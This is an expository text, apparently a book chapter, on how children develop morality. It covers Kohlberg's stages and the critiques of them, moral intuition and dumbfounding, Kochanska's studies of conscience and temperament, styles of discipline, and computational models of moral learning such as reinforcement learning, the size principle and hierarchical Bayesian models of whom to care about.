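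Kohlberg divided each level into two stages and claimed that people go through the six stages in order, without skipping any. The best evidence for this is a study of 58 American boys whom he and his colleagues interviewed every three or four years for up to 20 years. The participants generally moved up one stage at a time and seldom moved back. But few reached the postconventional level, and answers at the sixth stage were so rare that Kohlberg stopped scoring it separately.

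The order could partly reflect how hard it is to put reasons into words. A ten-year-old may feel that the woman's life matters more than the chemist's money long before he can explain this in terms of rights. The preschoolers in Turiel's interviews had also moved beyond simple obedience, although they would have done poorly on a question about Heinz.

### Women, villages and conduct

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected in 1982 that he had built his theory on interviews with boys and treated reasoning about rights as the highest form of morality. She compared two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake said that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy thought he should find another way, perhaps by borrowing the money or persuading the chemist, because if he went to prison his wife might fall ill again with nobody to help her. Kohlberg's scoring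 ranked Jake higher. Gilligan thought Amy's answer showed an equally mature morality, based on care and relationships.

Gilligan's claim about the sexes has held up poorly. Lawrence Walker reviewed the research in 1984 and found that men and women usually scored about the same on Kohlberg's test, especially when they had similar education and jobs. Later work found that women appeal to care slightly more than men, but each sex uses both kinds of reasoning. Her criticism of the scoring doesn't depend on a sex difference, however, since Amy may still have thought more carefully than Jake about what would help the sick woman.

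A similar objection concerns culture. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* reports that people in collectivist societies more often give conventional reasons, while people in individualist ones more often appeal to abstract principles. Kohlberg thought that limited education and rigid social structures hold people back. Alternatively, his highest level may describe a Western ideal, and other societies may have equally sophisticated moralities based on a different view of how people are related to each other. John Snarey's 1985 review of 45 studies in 27 countries supports Kohlberg on the earlier stages, which appeared in roughly the expected order almost everywhere, but postconventional answers were rare or absent in villages and traditional communities. The early stages may therefore be widespread, but interviews can't establish that the last ones are *better*,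 because that is a philosophical judgement.

Good reasoning might also make little difference to conduct. Augusto Blasi's 1980 review found that most studies reported some link between moral reasoning and behaviour, though usually a modest one. Kohlberg accepted that people need willpower and a sense of responsibility as well as a judgement about what is right, but including these other factors makes it harder to test whether the reasoning itself matters. Understanding other minds doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Hao and Liu tested 204 people in Beijing and found that children with a better theory of mind were more likely to help the experimenter. Adolescents with a better theory of mind were less likely to help, and among adults there was no relation.

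### Whether the verdict comes first

Jonathan Haidt's more radical objection is that people mostly reach moral verdicts first and look for reasons afterwards. According to Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, he holds that moral intuitions come from rapid emotional reactions, and that people reason largely to justify those intuitions and persuade others. If he is right, Kohlberg was measuring how well people defend their verdicts rather than how they reach them.

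In an experiment from 2000, Haidt and two colleagues told students about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, using two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said it was wrong. They mentioned birth defects or emotional harm, and when the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out, many still said it was wrong but admitted they couldn't explain why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

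But a student may reasonably doubt that the siblings will come to no harm, whatever the story says. Edward Royzman and colleagues reported in 2015 that many people did doubt it, and that few were truly dumbfounded once the researchers took this into account. Haidt also relied on experiments in which disgust, for instance from a bad smell, seemed to make people's moral judgements harsher. A later meta-analysis found that the effect was small at best and might disappear after correcting for unpublished results.

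A quick intuition can depend on earlier reasoning. An experienced driver brakes for a child at the kerb without thinking, though she once had to learn why. Someone who worked out years ago that her parents' prejudices were unfair may now feel immediate anger at a racist joke. An experiment that measured only her anger would not detect that earlier reasoning.

Haidt allows that one person's reasons can change another person's intuitions, and young children already use reasons in this way. In Proft, Waddington and Köymen (2025), pairs of five-year-olds discussed a wrongdoer whose intentions they had not been told. In the first of three studies, they concluded that he had acted on purpose if he was smiling and by accident if he looked shocked. When his face was blank, they were no more likely to choose one answer than the other.

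*Five‐year‐old children value reasons in apologies for belief‐based accidents* found that five-year-olds, unlike four-year-olds, understood that an explanation matters more when someone acts on a false belief than when she does something unintentionally. If a child takes another's coat and only says sorry, the others still don't know whether she was stealing it. Explaining that she thought it was hers gives them a reason to change their minds about her.

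## Conscience, guilt and the adoption of rules as one's own

A boy's conscience may make him feel bad all day about stealing someone's coat, even if nobody finds out. Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, has spent decades studying why some young children follow rules when they are alone and others don't. She found that forceful discipline generally goes with a weaker conscience, and that fearful and fearless children seem to need different things from their parents. It is harder to show that parents cause these differences, because children provoke some of the treatment they get and inherit their parents' genes.

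### Guilt, shame and fear of being caught

Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, call conscience an inner guiding system. Conscience in this sense combines conduct, feeling and self-understanding that hold without supervision. Suppose a mother tells her three-year-old, Rosa, not to touch a music box, then leaves the room. If Rosa's conscience covers this rule, she leaves the box alone, would feel bad if she touched it, and thinks of herself as a girl who doesn't do such things. Conscience develops through internalisation, the process by which a child comes to follow a rule as her own.

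Suppose Rosa opens the box and the dancer snaps off. If she feels guilt, she thinks about what she did and wants to mend the dancer or own up. If she feels shame, she thinks she is a bad girl and wants to hide. If she only fears being caught, she stops worrying when her mother blames the cat. *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function* likewise defines guilt by a focus on the wrongful act, concern for the person harmed and a wish to repair the damage.

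Guilt and shame also seem to be associated with different behaviour. *Childhood Disorder* describes a study of 1,099 people, about two thirds of them children or adolescents, in which those more prone to guilt were less aggressive and handled anger more constructively. Those more prone to shame reacted worse. But Kochanska and Aksan think it premature to separate the two in very young children, who tend to show a blend of unpleasant emotions after doing something wrong. What they call guilt in a two-year-old may therefore include some shame and fear of a scolding.

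### The forbidden shelf and the broken bear

Kochanska's group tests whether children keep a rule on their own by leaving them alone with something tempting. In *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001) followed 108 children in Iowa, seeing them at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. The laboratory had a low shelf of very attractive toys. The mother told her child not to touch them and enforced the rule during play and snacks, then left the child alone in the room for eight minutes. From 33 months, the children were also left alone for five minutes to finish a dull job, putting away a heap of other toys. In some of Kochanska's other tests, children play games with prizes they can win only by cheating.

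Guilt is harder to study, because the child has to believe that she has done harm. An experimenter shows her an object, explains how precious it is and gets her to promise to be careful. The object, which the experimenter has rigged, then falls apart in the child's hands. The experimenter expresses mild regret, waits a minute, asks what happened and leaves for 30 seconds, then returns with an intact copy and reassures the child. Coders note whether the child looked away, tensed up, confessed or apologised. *Parental socialization of guilt and shame in early childhood* describes a version in which the object is the experimenter's favourite childhood teddy bear, whose arm and leg come off.

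In *The Autonomic Signature of Guilt in Children*, 3 of 14 children avoided the experimenter's gaze before a toy broke, and 10 did so afterwards. Twelve tried to repair the toy. Looking away could just as well be a sign of fear. Trying to repair the toy is better evidence of guilt, although a frightened child might also want it mended before the adult comes back.

Kochanska found stronger evidence in the same children's behavior at 56 months, when they had little reason to fear getting caught. Those who had shown more guilt after mishaps were less likely to break rules. Fearful children showed more guilt, which helped explain why they broke fewer rules.

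A child's conscience is only moderately consistent over time. According to Kochanska and Aksan, correlations between earlier and later assessments typically range from the 0.30s to the 0.60s. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is 9 per cent for a correlation of 0.3 and 36 per cent for 0.6. A child's conduct on a single afternoon is therefore a poor guide to her character, though averages over many tests are better.

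A child can also keep rules without feeling much guilt. Kochanska, Barry and colleagues (2009), in *Guilt and Effortful Control*, compared guilt with effortful control, the ability to hold back a first impulse and do something else. Better effortful control predicted less disruptive behavior later among children who felt little guilt, but made no difference among those very prone to it. They suggest that memories of past wrongdoing make a guilt-prone child uneasy enough to stop without deliberate effort, much as Blair thought a victim's remembered distress does.

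Children's self-understanding may also play a part. Kochanska, in *Children's conscience during toddler and preschool years, moral self*, reports that parents and teachers rated children as more competent and better behaved at 80 months if they had internalised both parents' rules more strongly when younger. For the mothers' rules, the child's "moral self", her view of herself as someone who behaves well or badly, statistically accounted for the link.

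### Willing and grudging obedience

While the mothers were still in the room, Kochanska's group also recorded how their children obeyed. A child shows committed compliance if she looks at the forbidden toys, says something like "no touch" and turns away by herself. She shows situational compliance if she stops when her mother speaks but soon returns to the shelf. When tidying up, a child showing committed compliance moves from pile to pile without prompting and may clap when a toy lands in the basket, while a child showing situational compliance picks up toys only as long as her mother keeps prompting her.

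Only committed compliance predicted whether children followed the rules when alone, both at the same age and later, even after the researchers accounted for how forceful the mothers were. So the obedience a parent gets by constant pressure may mostly disappear when she leaves the room.

However, the link held only within each type of task. Children who willingly left the shelf alone in front of their mothers also did so when they were by themselves, but this did not predict whether they would tidy up. All the children found tidying much harder than not touching. These results fit better with children adopting rules one by one than with their becoming generally conscientious.

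These findings are also open to the objection that a child who turns away from the toys while her mother is present is already doing what the later test measures, so the prediction may show only that children keep behaving the same way. *Toddlers' Responsive Imitation Predicts Preschool-Age Conscience* started from a different behaviour. Mothers showed their toddlers actions to copy at 14 and 22 months, and the more eager imitators had a stronger conscience at 33 and 45 months, as measured by both guilt and conduct. Copying involves no prohibition, so the common factor is more likely to be a willingness to go along with the mother.

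### What fearful and fearless children need

Kochanska's best-known finding is that the kind of parenting that predicts a strong conscience depends on the child's temperament. For *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments* (1997), she assessed 103 children at two or three years old, then saw 99 of them again at four and 90 at five. Among children who had been fearful toddlers, gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience at four. Among those who had been fearless, a secure attachment to the mother and her responsiveness predicted conscience at both four and five.

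Kochanska argues that discipline works by making a child slightly anxious. A quiet "no" is enough to do this to a fearful child, who then connects the discomfort with what she did, but a fearless child barely notices it. If her mother raised the pressure until she reacted, she would probably be too angry to take the lesson in. A warm relationship gives her another reason to cooperate, because she enjoys being with her mother and wants it to go well. In one longitudinal study that Kochanska and Aksan review, children whose relationships with their mothers were warm and cooperative in the first two years enjoyed their mothers' company more in the third year, and this enjoyment predicted better conduct at about age five.

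The laboratory has tested the finding again several times, with mixed results. The same pattern appeared when the researchers measured fearfulness by how strongly children's skin reacted to emotional stimuli. Kochanska, Aksan and Joy (2007), in *Children's Fearfulness as a Moderator of Parenting in Early Socialization*, studied two groups of families, one of 106 and one of 102. In both, a good relationship with the mother predicted later success for relatively fearless children. A good relationship with the father, measured only in the second group, was not especially important for them. Among fearful children, only the fathers' use of force predicted poor results. These effects appeared only with measures from the second year of life. In a newer sample of 200 Midwestern families, warmth between mother and child predicted fewer broken rules at age four and a half only among fearless children,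 and forceful mothering predicted more broken rules only among fearful children. In that sample, fearfulness did not affect how the fathers' warmth or use of force related to rule-breaking.

*The Moderating Effects of Parenting Styles in the Association Between Behavioral Inhibition*, an independent study by Cornell and Frick, suggests that firmness may help a fearless child, contrary to what Kochanska would expect. It examined 87 preschoolers whom teachers had identified as very inhibited or very uninhibited. The inhibited children felt more guilt regardless of parenting. The uninhibited ones felt less guilt if their mothers disciplined them inconsistently, and more if their mothers were authoritarian. But the mothers reported both their own parenting and their children's guilt, and a strict mother may mistake a child's fear of punishment for remorse. *Psychopathic Traits in Childhood*,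 a Spanish study, found that parental warmth predicted a stronger conscience a year later. The evidence that this depended on fearlessness was marginal, and the paper describes the direction of the effect inconsistently.

Some of this variation is to be expected with samples of about 100. If warmth correlates 0.4 with conscience in one group and not at all in the other, a study of 50 fearful and 50 fearless children will detect the difference only slightly more than half the time. Failure to find a difference is therefore weak evidence against Kochanska's theory. But each study measured several kinds of parenting and conscience, for one or both parents and at various ages, so a few differences between fearful and fearless children could turn up by chance.

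Meta-analysis provides only indirect evidence. In 2016 Slagt and colleagues pooled studies of many childhood outcomes and found that parenting mattered more for children prone to negative emotions. But those emotions include both anger and fear, which can have different effects. In the sample of 200 families, a warm relationship between mother and child was associated with less rule-breaking among both easily angered and fearless children. The best-supported finding is that a mother's warmth is important for fearless children, although most of the evidence comes from one laboratory and largely from White families in the Midwest.

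### Explaining, forcing and withdrawing love

Martin Hoffman distinguished three ways of responding to a child who has hurt someone. If a boy kicks over his friend's tower of blocks, his father could smack him or take his toys away, which Hoffman called power assertion. He could turn his back and say he doesn't want to be with such a nasty boy, which is love withdrawal. Or he could say, "Look, he's crying. He spent all morning on that, and you knocked it down." Hoffman called this induction, and thought it worked best of the three for getting children to internalise rules.

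Induction directs the boy's attention to his friend. He feels some of the friend's distress, and because his father has told him that he caused it, the feeling becomes guilt. The next time he wants to kick a tower, he may remember the crying. The other two methods direct his attention to himself, since a smack makes him think about being hurt and a turned back about losing his father's love. Hoffman accepted that a father may need some firmness to make a boy listen, but thought that too much would leave the boy too upset to take in the explanation.

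Force may also teach the boy the wrong reason for behaving well. If he leaves towers alone because his father threatened him, he has no reason to do so when his father is out. Material rewards may have made toddlers less helpful later for a similar reason. Kochanska and Aksan add that force makes the child resentful, so he blames the parent for the trouble instead of himself. In Kochanska's studies, the children of more forceful mothers showed less guilt and kept fewer rules, although Freud had thought that children develop guilt partly from fear of their parents' power.

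That is good evidence against relying on force, but much weaker evidence for drawing a child's attention to the victim. A mother can be gentle without mentioning anybody's feelings, and a child who touches the toys on the laboratory shelf harms nobody. To test Hoffman's theory, researchers would need to compare how children treat other people when their parents are equally gentle but some talk about the victim and others only state the rule. The theory also implies that induction should help least with children who react weakly to others' distress, as callous children do.

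Even a good explanation may not lead a child to adopt a rule. In 1994 Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow proposed that internalisation takes two steps: the child must first perceive the parent's message accurately and then accept it. A boy whose father says only "Be nice!" may not know which of the last five things he did was the problem. Another boy may understand the message but reject it because his sister did the same thing yesterday and got away with it. Grusec and Goodnow thought that children are more likely to accept a message if the discipline seems fair, if they want to please the parent, and if they feel that the conclusion is partly their own.

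On this view, no method of discipline works best for every child and every offence. The theory fits Kochanska's fearless children well, since their relationship with their mothers gives them a reason to accept what their mothers say. Its weakness is that researchers can explain almost any failure of discipline afterwards by claiming that the child either misunderstood or disagreed. It becomes testable if they ask the child what the parent wanted and, separately, whether the parent was right.

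### Whether parents cause the difference

A boy who empties every cupboard gets shouted at more than his placid sister. If he later breaks more rules, the shouting may be a result of his temperament rather than a cause of the rule-breaking. *Fearlessness as an Underlying Mechanism Leading to Conduct Problems*, based on children in Spain, concludes that fearless children probably lead their parents to treat them more harshly and less warmly. This is a difficulty for Kochanska's account of fearless children, because the children who most need a warm relationship may be the least likely to get one.

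Her group tried to allow for such effects. Mothers' use of force still predicted less guilt after the researchers controlled for the child's earlier guilt, and worse conduct after they controlled for defiance. These controls make a purely child-driven explanation less likely, but they account only for what the researchers measured, and the measures are imperfect.

Comparing siblings rules out differences in family income or neighbourhood as explanations, because siblings share both. *Child fear reactivity and sex as moderators* studied two children in each of 151 mostly African American, low-income families, one aged about two and the other about four. Within families, the link between a mother's negative parenting and behaviour problems a year later depended on how fearful the child was. But siblings differ in temperament, so one may still provoke more harshness than the other.

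Shared genes could also explain a link between parents' shouting and children's rule-breaking. An impulsive father may shout a lot and pass on his impulsiveness to his children, who would then break more rules even if the shouting had no effect. *Heritable, Prenatal, and Environmental Pathways of Parental Stress* describes effortful control, which predicts conscience, as partly heritable. Studies of children living with their biological parents cannot separate the effects of a father's shouting from those of his genes.

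Twin studies measure the genetic contribution more directly, though most of them concern prosocial behaviour rather than conscience. Hur and Rushton (2007), in *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, asked the mothers of 514 pairs of South Korean twins aged two to nine to rate their children's prosocial behaviour. They attributed 55 per cent of the variation to genes and 45 per cent to non-shared environment, which covers everything else that makes twins in the same family differ, including measurement error. These figures would fit correlations of about 0.55 between identical twins and 0.28 between fraternal twins. Growing up in the same family had no reliable effect of its own.

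Estimates of genetic influence on prosocial behaviour depend heavily on how researchers measure it. *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood* cites heritability estimates of 60 to 69 per cent from parents' reports on seven-year-olds, but no significant genetic influence on what children aged seven to nine did in an experimental task. A parent's report covers months of behaviour, while one task captures a few minutes, so chance may have hidden a genetic effect in the experiment. Parents may also exaggerate how alike identical twins are, which would inflate the estimates from reports. A mother's general impression of her child may also affect her ratings of different behaviours. In *The prosocial personality and its facets*, Knafo-Noam, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2015) asked the mothers of 183 pairs of Israeli twins about sharing, social concern, kindness,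 helping and empathic concern, and found that all five were correlated.

The Korean result does not show that parents have no influence. The shared-family effect covers only influences that make twins alike, and parents may treat two children differently. Kochanska's theory also holds that gentle discipline works mainly on fearful children. If so, and if fearfulness is partly genetic, identical twins will respond similarly to the same mother, while fraternal twins will often respond differently. A standard twin analysis would count this pattern as a genetic effect, although it would disappear if the mother changed her methods, so heritability can be high even when parents matter a good deal.

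Adoption studies can better separate the influence of parenting from that of inherited temperament, because adoptive parents do not pass on their genes to the child. If their gentleness still predicts the child's conscience, inherited temperament is a less likely explanation, though the child's behaviour may affect how the parents treat her.

A randomised trial would deal with both problems. Researchers would randomly assign half the parents to learn gentler discipline, and later leave each child in the study alone with a forbidden toy. If the training improved rule-keeping by 0.3 standard deviations, a modest effect, the trial would need about 350 families for an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a difference of that size between the benefits for fearful and fearless children would take about four times as many families. Audun Dahl's experiment on encouraging infants to help shows on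 a small scale that adults can change how young children behave, but it did not test whether the infants would follow a rule when alone.

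## How moral values and rules could be learned

A trial might show that gentler discipline helps children keep rules when they are alone, but not how they learn what a rule forbids or why breaking it comes to feel bad. Psychologists and philosophers have tried to explain this, and how children decide whose interests matter, with theories of learning from computer science and statistics. These theories rely mostly on domain-general learning, which works the same way whether the subject is morality, grammar or the layout of a town. For example, Endress and Ahmed (2022) suggest that people may learn which behaviour a group finds acceptable through mechanisms like those they use to learn a language.

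Much of this work shows what learning could achieve rather than what children actually do. A chapter on moral learning in *The Routledge Handbook of Moral Epistemology* (2018) argues that habit learning and statistical learning have significant limits as explanations of moral judgement.

### How an act comes to feel bad

In reinforcement learning, a creature attaches a value to an act and adjusts it according to what happens next. A simple version of the rule is

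$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha (r - V)$$

Here $V$ is the value of the act and $r$ is how good or bad the result was. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves $V$ toward $r$. Suppose a girl has no feelings yet about pulling hair, so $V$ is 0. Her learning rate is 0.2, and a victim's distress counts as an $r$ of −1. Each time she pulls her brother's hair and upsets him, $V$ moves a fifth of the remaining distance to −1. It falls to −0.20 after the first time, −0.36 after the second, −0.49 after the third and about −0.89 after the tenth. The steps get smaller because the result surprises her less each time.

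This quantifies Blair's idea that a victim's distress makes the act unpleasant. The value can also spread to earlier steps. *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017) describes how a rat that has found cheese by turning right out of a red room comes to treat arriving in that room as a reward. It can then learn the turn that leads there, and so on back through the maze. Likewise, if pulling hair has a value of −0.49, reaching for someone's hair leads to something bad. By the same rule, the value of reaching drops to about −0.10 the first time, so the girl may start to feel uneasy before she has touched anyone.

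This kind of learning produces a feeling about an act but no reason for that feeling. A nurse who vaccinates babies often makes them cry, and if she learned only from their crying, she would come to feel that vaccination was terrible. To understand why it isn't, she has to know that vaccines protect babies from disease.

### Habit, planning and a pretend assault

The formula describes what computer scientists call model-free learning, because it stores a value for an act without representing how the act leads to its result. In model-based learning, a creature learns how acts lead to results, predicts what each act would probably lead to and chooses accordingly. This takes more memory and effort and allows more mistakes, but it lets the creature change its behaviour as soon as the facts change. In 2013 Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett independently proposed that people use both methods in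 moral judgement.

An experiment with rats shows the difference between planning and habit. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then let it eat its fill elsewhere and put it back. A rat that was planning would not press the lever, because it no longer wants food. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing, which suggests that pressing itself has acquired a value. Habits can also work against kindness, as they did in the rats that kept pressing a well-practised lever after it began to shock a neighbour.

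Suppose an experimenter hands a student a disabled gun and asks him to fire it in her face. Both know that nothing will happen. If he considered only the consequences, he would have little reason to refuse, but if he has learned to feel bad about shooting people, he will feel bad even though the gun doesn't work. In a 2012 experiment by Cushman and three colleagues, people's blood vessels constricted more, a sign of stress, when they carried out pretend assaults like this one than when they watched someone else do it or made similar harmless movements. If only the thought of an injury had upset them, watching should have upset them about as much.

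A student who refuses may still be planning, since he may fear an accident or worry about looking like someone who enjoys this. We can use the formula to test this. Each harmless repetition has a result of 0, so a learned aversion of −0.89 should shrink by a fifth each time, to about −0.46 after three. A worry about appearances should depend more on who is watching.

### What a rule forbids

A child who feels bad about an act doesn't yet have a rule, because a rule also covers acts she has never tried. Suppose Ella hears a nursery carer tell off three children, one for unlatching the rabbit's hutch, one for propping its door open and one for lifting the rabbit out. The rule may be that children must not release the rabbit, or that they must make sure it doesn't get out. Walking past an open hutch breaks only the second rule. Philosophers call the first rule act-based, because it forbids causing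 a result but not allowing it, and the second consequence-based.

All three examples fit both rules. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that a learner can still choose between them by what statisticians call the size principle, which also plays a part in theories of how children learn words. Say the narrow rule covers 4 kinds of case and the broad one covers those and 4 more, making 8. If examples turn up at random from whatever the rule forbids, any particular kind has a 1 in 4 chance of turning up under the narrow rule and a 1 in 8 chance under the broad one. For three examples the ratio is

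$$\frac{(1/4)^3}{(1/8)^3} = 8$$

So the evidence favours the narrow rule by 8 to 1. If Ella thought the two rules equally likely at first, she should now be about 89 per cent sure of the narrow one. Nobody got into trouble for walking past, so she infers that it is allowed, even though nobody has told her so.

This depends on how Ella's examples are selected. A carer easily spots the child who unlatched the hutch but seldom notices the one who walked past. If adults only tell children off for active offences, the three examples are equally likely under both rules, and Ella has learned nothing about which is right. She would have to allow for what adults tend to notice, and it is unclear whether children do this.

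Nichols's group also tested how people interpret a new rule. Participants inferred that the rule was act-based after a single example of someone deliberately causing a result. The size principle alone cannot easily explain this, because if the act-based rule covers 4 kinds of case and the broader rule covers 8, one example favours the act-based rule only 2 to 1. Participants probably expected an act-based rule from the start.

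The expectation that a new rule will be act-based could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, propose that people learn it from other rules. If every bag of marbles a boy has opened held marbles of one colour, he will expect the same of the next bag and guess its colour after seeing one marble. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this kind of general expectation an overhypothesis. Most rules that people know are act-based. The rule against stealing, for example, forbids a person to steal but does not usually require her to stop others from stealing. So people may come to expect any new rule to be act-based. If this explanation is right, someone who has learned mostly consequence-based rules should expect a new one to be consequence-based too. If people like this still expected act-based rules, that would fit better with an innate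 bias.

Nichols's *Rational rules* also applies statistical learning to cases that no rule mentions. People generally assume that whatever nobody has forbidden is allowed. This is a sensible guess in a nursery, where Ella has heard that she mustn't open the hutch or throw sand but has never had a list of everything she may do. In a museum where a notice lists the few objects that visitors may touch, they would do better to assume that they mustn't touch anything else.

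### Learning whom to care about

A child who knows a full set of rules still has to decide how much to give up for a cousin or a stranger. Societies differ on this. Hiring a brother counts as corruption in some places and as a duty in others. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) presents a mathematical model of how a child might learn their own society's answer by watching what people do.

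The model starts with how a person values outcomes. If $R_i$ is person $i$'s own welfare and $R_j$ is someone else's, the value of an outcome to $i$ is

$$U_i = (1-\gamma_i)\,R_i + \gamma_i \sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}\, R_j$$

The number $\gamma_i$ measures how much she cares about others compared with herself, and $c_{ij}$ how much she cares about person $j$ in particular. To avoid a separate, unexplained number for everybody she might ever meet, the model builds $c_{ij}$ out of general principles:

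$$c_{ij} = \phi_{ij} + \sum_{p} w_i^p\, f^p(i,j)$$

Each principle $p$ refers to a relationship, such as being family, belonging to the same group, having helped each other, or simply being a person. The term $f^p(i,j)$ is 1 if persons $i$ and $j$ have that relationship and 0 if they don't, and $w_i^p$ is the weight person $i$ gives the principle. The last term, $\phi_{ij}$, covers personal feelings that the principles leave out, such as love for a particular friend.

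A child can estimate these weights from people's choices. Suppose her aunt can give up 2 units of her own welfare to give a stranger 10, and the aunt's $\gamma$ is 0.5. Helping is then worth $0.5 \times (-2) + 0.5 \times 10c$, or $5c - 1$, to the aunt, which is positive only if $c$ is above 0.2. If the aunt helps, and has no special feeling for the stranger, she probably gives people in general a weight above 0.2. The child can't be certain, because the model assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what they value more. Bayes' rule combines the evidence from many such choices by raising the probability of the weights that best predict them.

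The model is *hierarchical* because the child estimates the values of individuals and of their group together. She assumes that people in a group have weights scattered around a common average, so she can use what she learns from her aunt and father to make a first guess about a neighbour she has never seen help anyone. In a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups, the learner observed 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, mostly by its own family and group. Its estimates of their weights quickly became accurate, but its estimates for the other group remained uncertain. A thousand decisions is about one a day for just under three years, which seems feasible for a child. But the simulated learner was given how much each option was worth to everyone involved, and a real child would often have to guess this.

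Knowing what her aunt values doesn't make the girl value it herself. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two ways she might come to do so. In external alignment, she moves her weights towards those of people she cares about, beginning with whoever looks after her. If her mother gives weight to the whole village, the girl starts to value the villagers too, and their weights then influence hers. In internal alignment, she adjusts her weights to fit her feelings about particular people. For example, a father who is hostile to gay people might learn that his son is gay. His principles give his son less weight than his love does, and he can reduce the conflict by giving more weight to people in general. He could also make an exception for his son, or love him less. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention these last two possibilities but don't simulate them.

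They then ran the model over many generations of agents who at first cared mainly about family and group. When a quarter of each generation formed an attachment to someone chosen at random, impartial principles outweighed the narrow ones after three generations. When agents formed attachments mostly with those they met often, the same change took about ten generations. Without internal alignment there was almost no change. This fits Greene's suggestion that American attitudes to gay people have changed faster than attitudes to race because gay children are often born into hostile families, while prejudiced White parents do not unexpectedly have a Black child.

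Once the simulated agents had become impartial, new attachments within their own groups did not narrow their moral concern again. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a "moral ratchet effect". The name is too strong, because that simulation included only new affections. In another simulation, an impartial learner's moral concern did narrow after it came to hate one individual.

This work did not test children, so it shows only that they could learn this way if the model's assumptions hold. One assumption is that people are inclined from the start to give some weight to others' welfare, which the paper treats as part of a universal human core. The model can therefore explain how a child who already cares about some people comes to care about more, but not why she cares about anyone. It also leaves out what people deserve for their effort or their offences, so it could not learn that a child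 who did more work should get more sweets.

### The argument that children hear too little

In his poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, Noam Chomsky claimed that children hear too few sentences, and are told too little about grammar, to learn their language by general methods, so they must be born knowing some of its principles. Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail have made similar arguments about morality. Dwyer points to the distinction between moral and conventional rules. Parents scold children both for hitting and for bad table manners, and seldom explain that these rules differ in kind, yet children come to treat them differently.

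Mikhail's best-known evidence comes from trolley dilemmas. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. People in a wide range of cultures tend to think pushing the man is worse, although few can coherently justify the difference and nobody seems to have taught it to them. To explain this, Mikhail argues that people have an innate moral grammar, a set of unconscious principles. One such principle is that harm is worse as a means to an end than as a side effect. In a common version of this view, cultures adjust the details, much as languages vary within a shared grammar.

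Learning theorists make several replies. Under the size principle, a few examples can carry more information than they seem to, because a learner can also use the fact that other examples never turn up. Greene once thought that the reaction to pushing the man came from an innate response to personal violence. He now thinks that learning plays the larger part. People everywhere have found that shoving someone hurts him, but they have not learned to associate switches with harm in this way. This would explain why cultures agree. It would also explain why people struggle to justify their answers, since a value learned by habit does not come with a reason. But experience of shoving cannot explain why people distinguish between acts that involve the same movement and differ only in whether the death is a means or a side effect. Greene infers that habit learning does not take account of side effects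 in general, but this needs more direct evidence.

In *Moral Learning: Conceptual foundations and normative relevance* (2017), the philosopher Peter Railton argues that an innate faculty would not remove the difficulty of learning from thin data. Before an infant can use an innate grammar, she has to pick speech out from other noises and recognise the same word in different voices. She learns to do this without lessons, from equally thin data. Railton suggests that if general learning can do this, it may also be able to do what nativists assign to a special faculty. His argument makes general learning a more serious rival to nativism, but doesn't show that general learning is enough, since picking out words may be easier than learning moral principles.

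Nativists could also reply that the size principle only explains how a child chooses between rules she can already consider. If Ella couldn't distinguish doing something from allowing it, no number of examples would lead her to a rule based on that distinction. However, she could have learned the distinction outside morality, by knocking over some cups and letting others fall. Nativists could then claim at most that children are born ready to apply such distinctions to right and wrong, which is a much weaker claim than that they are born with a moral grammar.

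### Learning from people and learning about them

Cecilia Heyes thinks psychologists on both sides have been too quick to attribute morality to nature. In *Is morality a gadget?* (2019), she asks whether children build their morality from what earlier generations pass on to them, as they do with reading. She says she has not yet been able to find out, partly because of a "nativist bias" in the field.

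One of her examples is emotional contagion, which many researchers take to be innate. She cites a 1971 study in which newborns cried more at recordings of their own crying than at another newborn's. They might therefore have learned the response by hearing themselves cry while upset. Jensen and colleagues report conflicting findings, however, so the evidence is weaker than she suggests. In a second, more striking study she cites, adults playing a game saw another person grimace when they themselves were smiling, or smile when they were grimacing. After only 16 such trials, they were more likely than other people to respond to a smile with a grimace and to a grimace with a smile. Experience can evidently reverse emotional contagion quickly, although an innate response might also be easy to retrain.

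Heyes's main contribution is to distinguish learning *about* people from learning *from* them. A baby learns to recognise faces by looking at them, and would learn just as well if the people she looked at couldn't recognise faces themselves. But a child can learn to read aloud only from someone who can already read. Heyes counts only this second kind as cultural learning, because only it passes a skill from one person to another. She thinks moral ideas can evolve by cultural selection only to the extent that children learn them in this way.

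The test helps sort theories of moral development. Suppose a girl grew up among adults who saw nothing wrong with hitting. She would still see that it made people cry, so both Blair and Turiel could explain how she came to think it wrong with little contribution from other people's morality. She could not discover in the same way that a pupil mustn't call a teacher by her first name, or how much she owes a second cousin, because learning these norms requires people who already hold them.

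People don't have to teach norms deliberately. Heyes says norms "leak" from the people who hold them. A boy trying to work out whom to bow to may notice that his relatives look pleased when he bows to his grandmother and puzzled when he bows to a tall cousin. Heyes also describes research in which parents talked to their four-year-olds about a picture book. The parents were as likely to say that children should help outsiders as members of their own group, but they mentioned fairness more often when explaining why to help members of the group. A child could pick up from this that fairness matters more within the group, even if no parent meant to suggest it.

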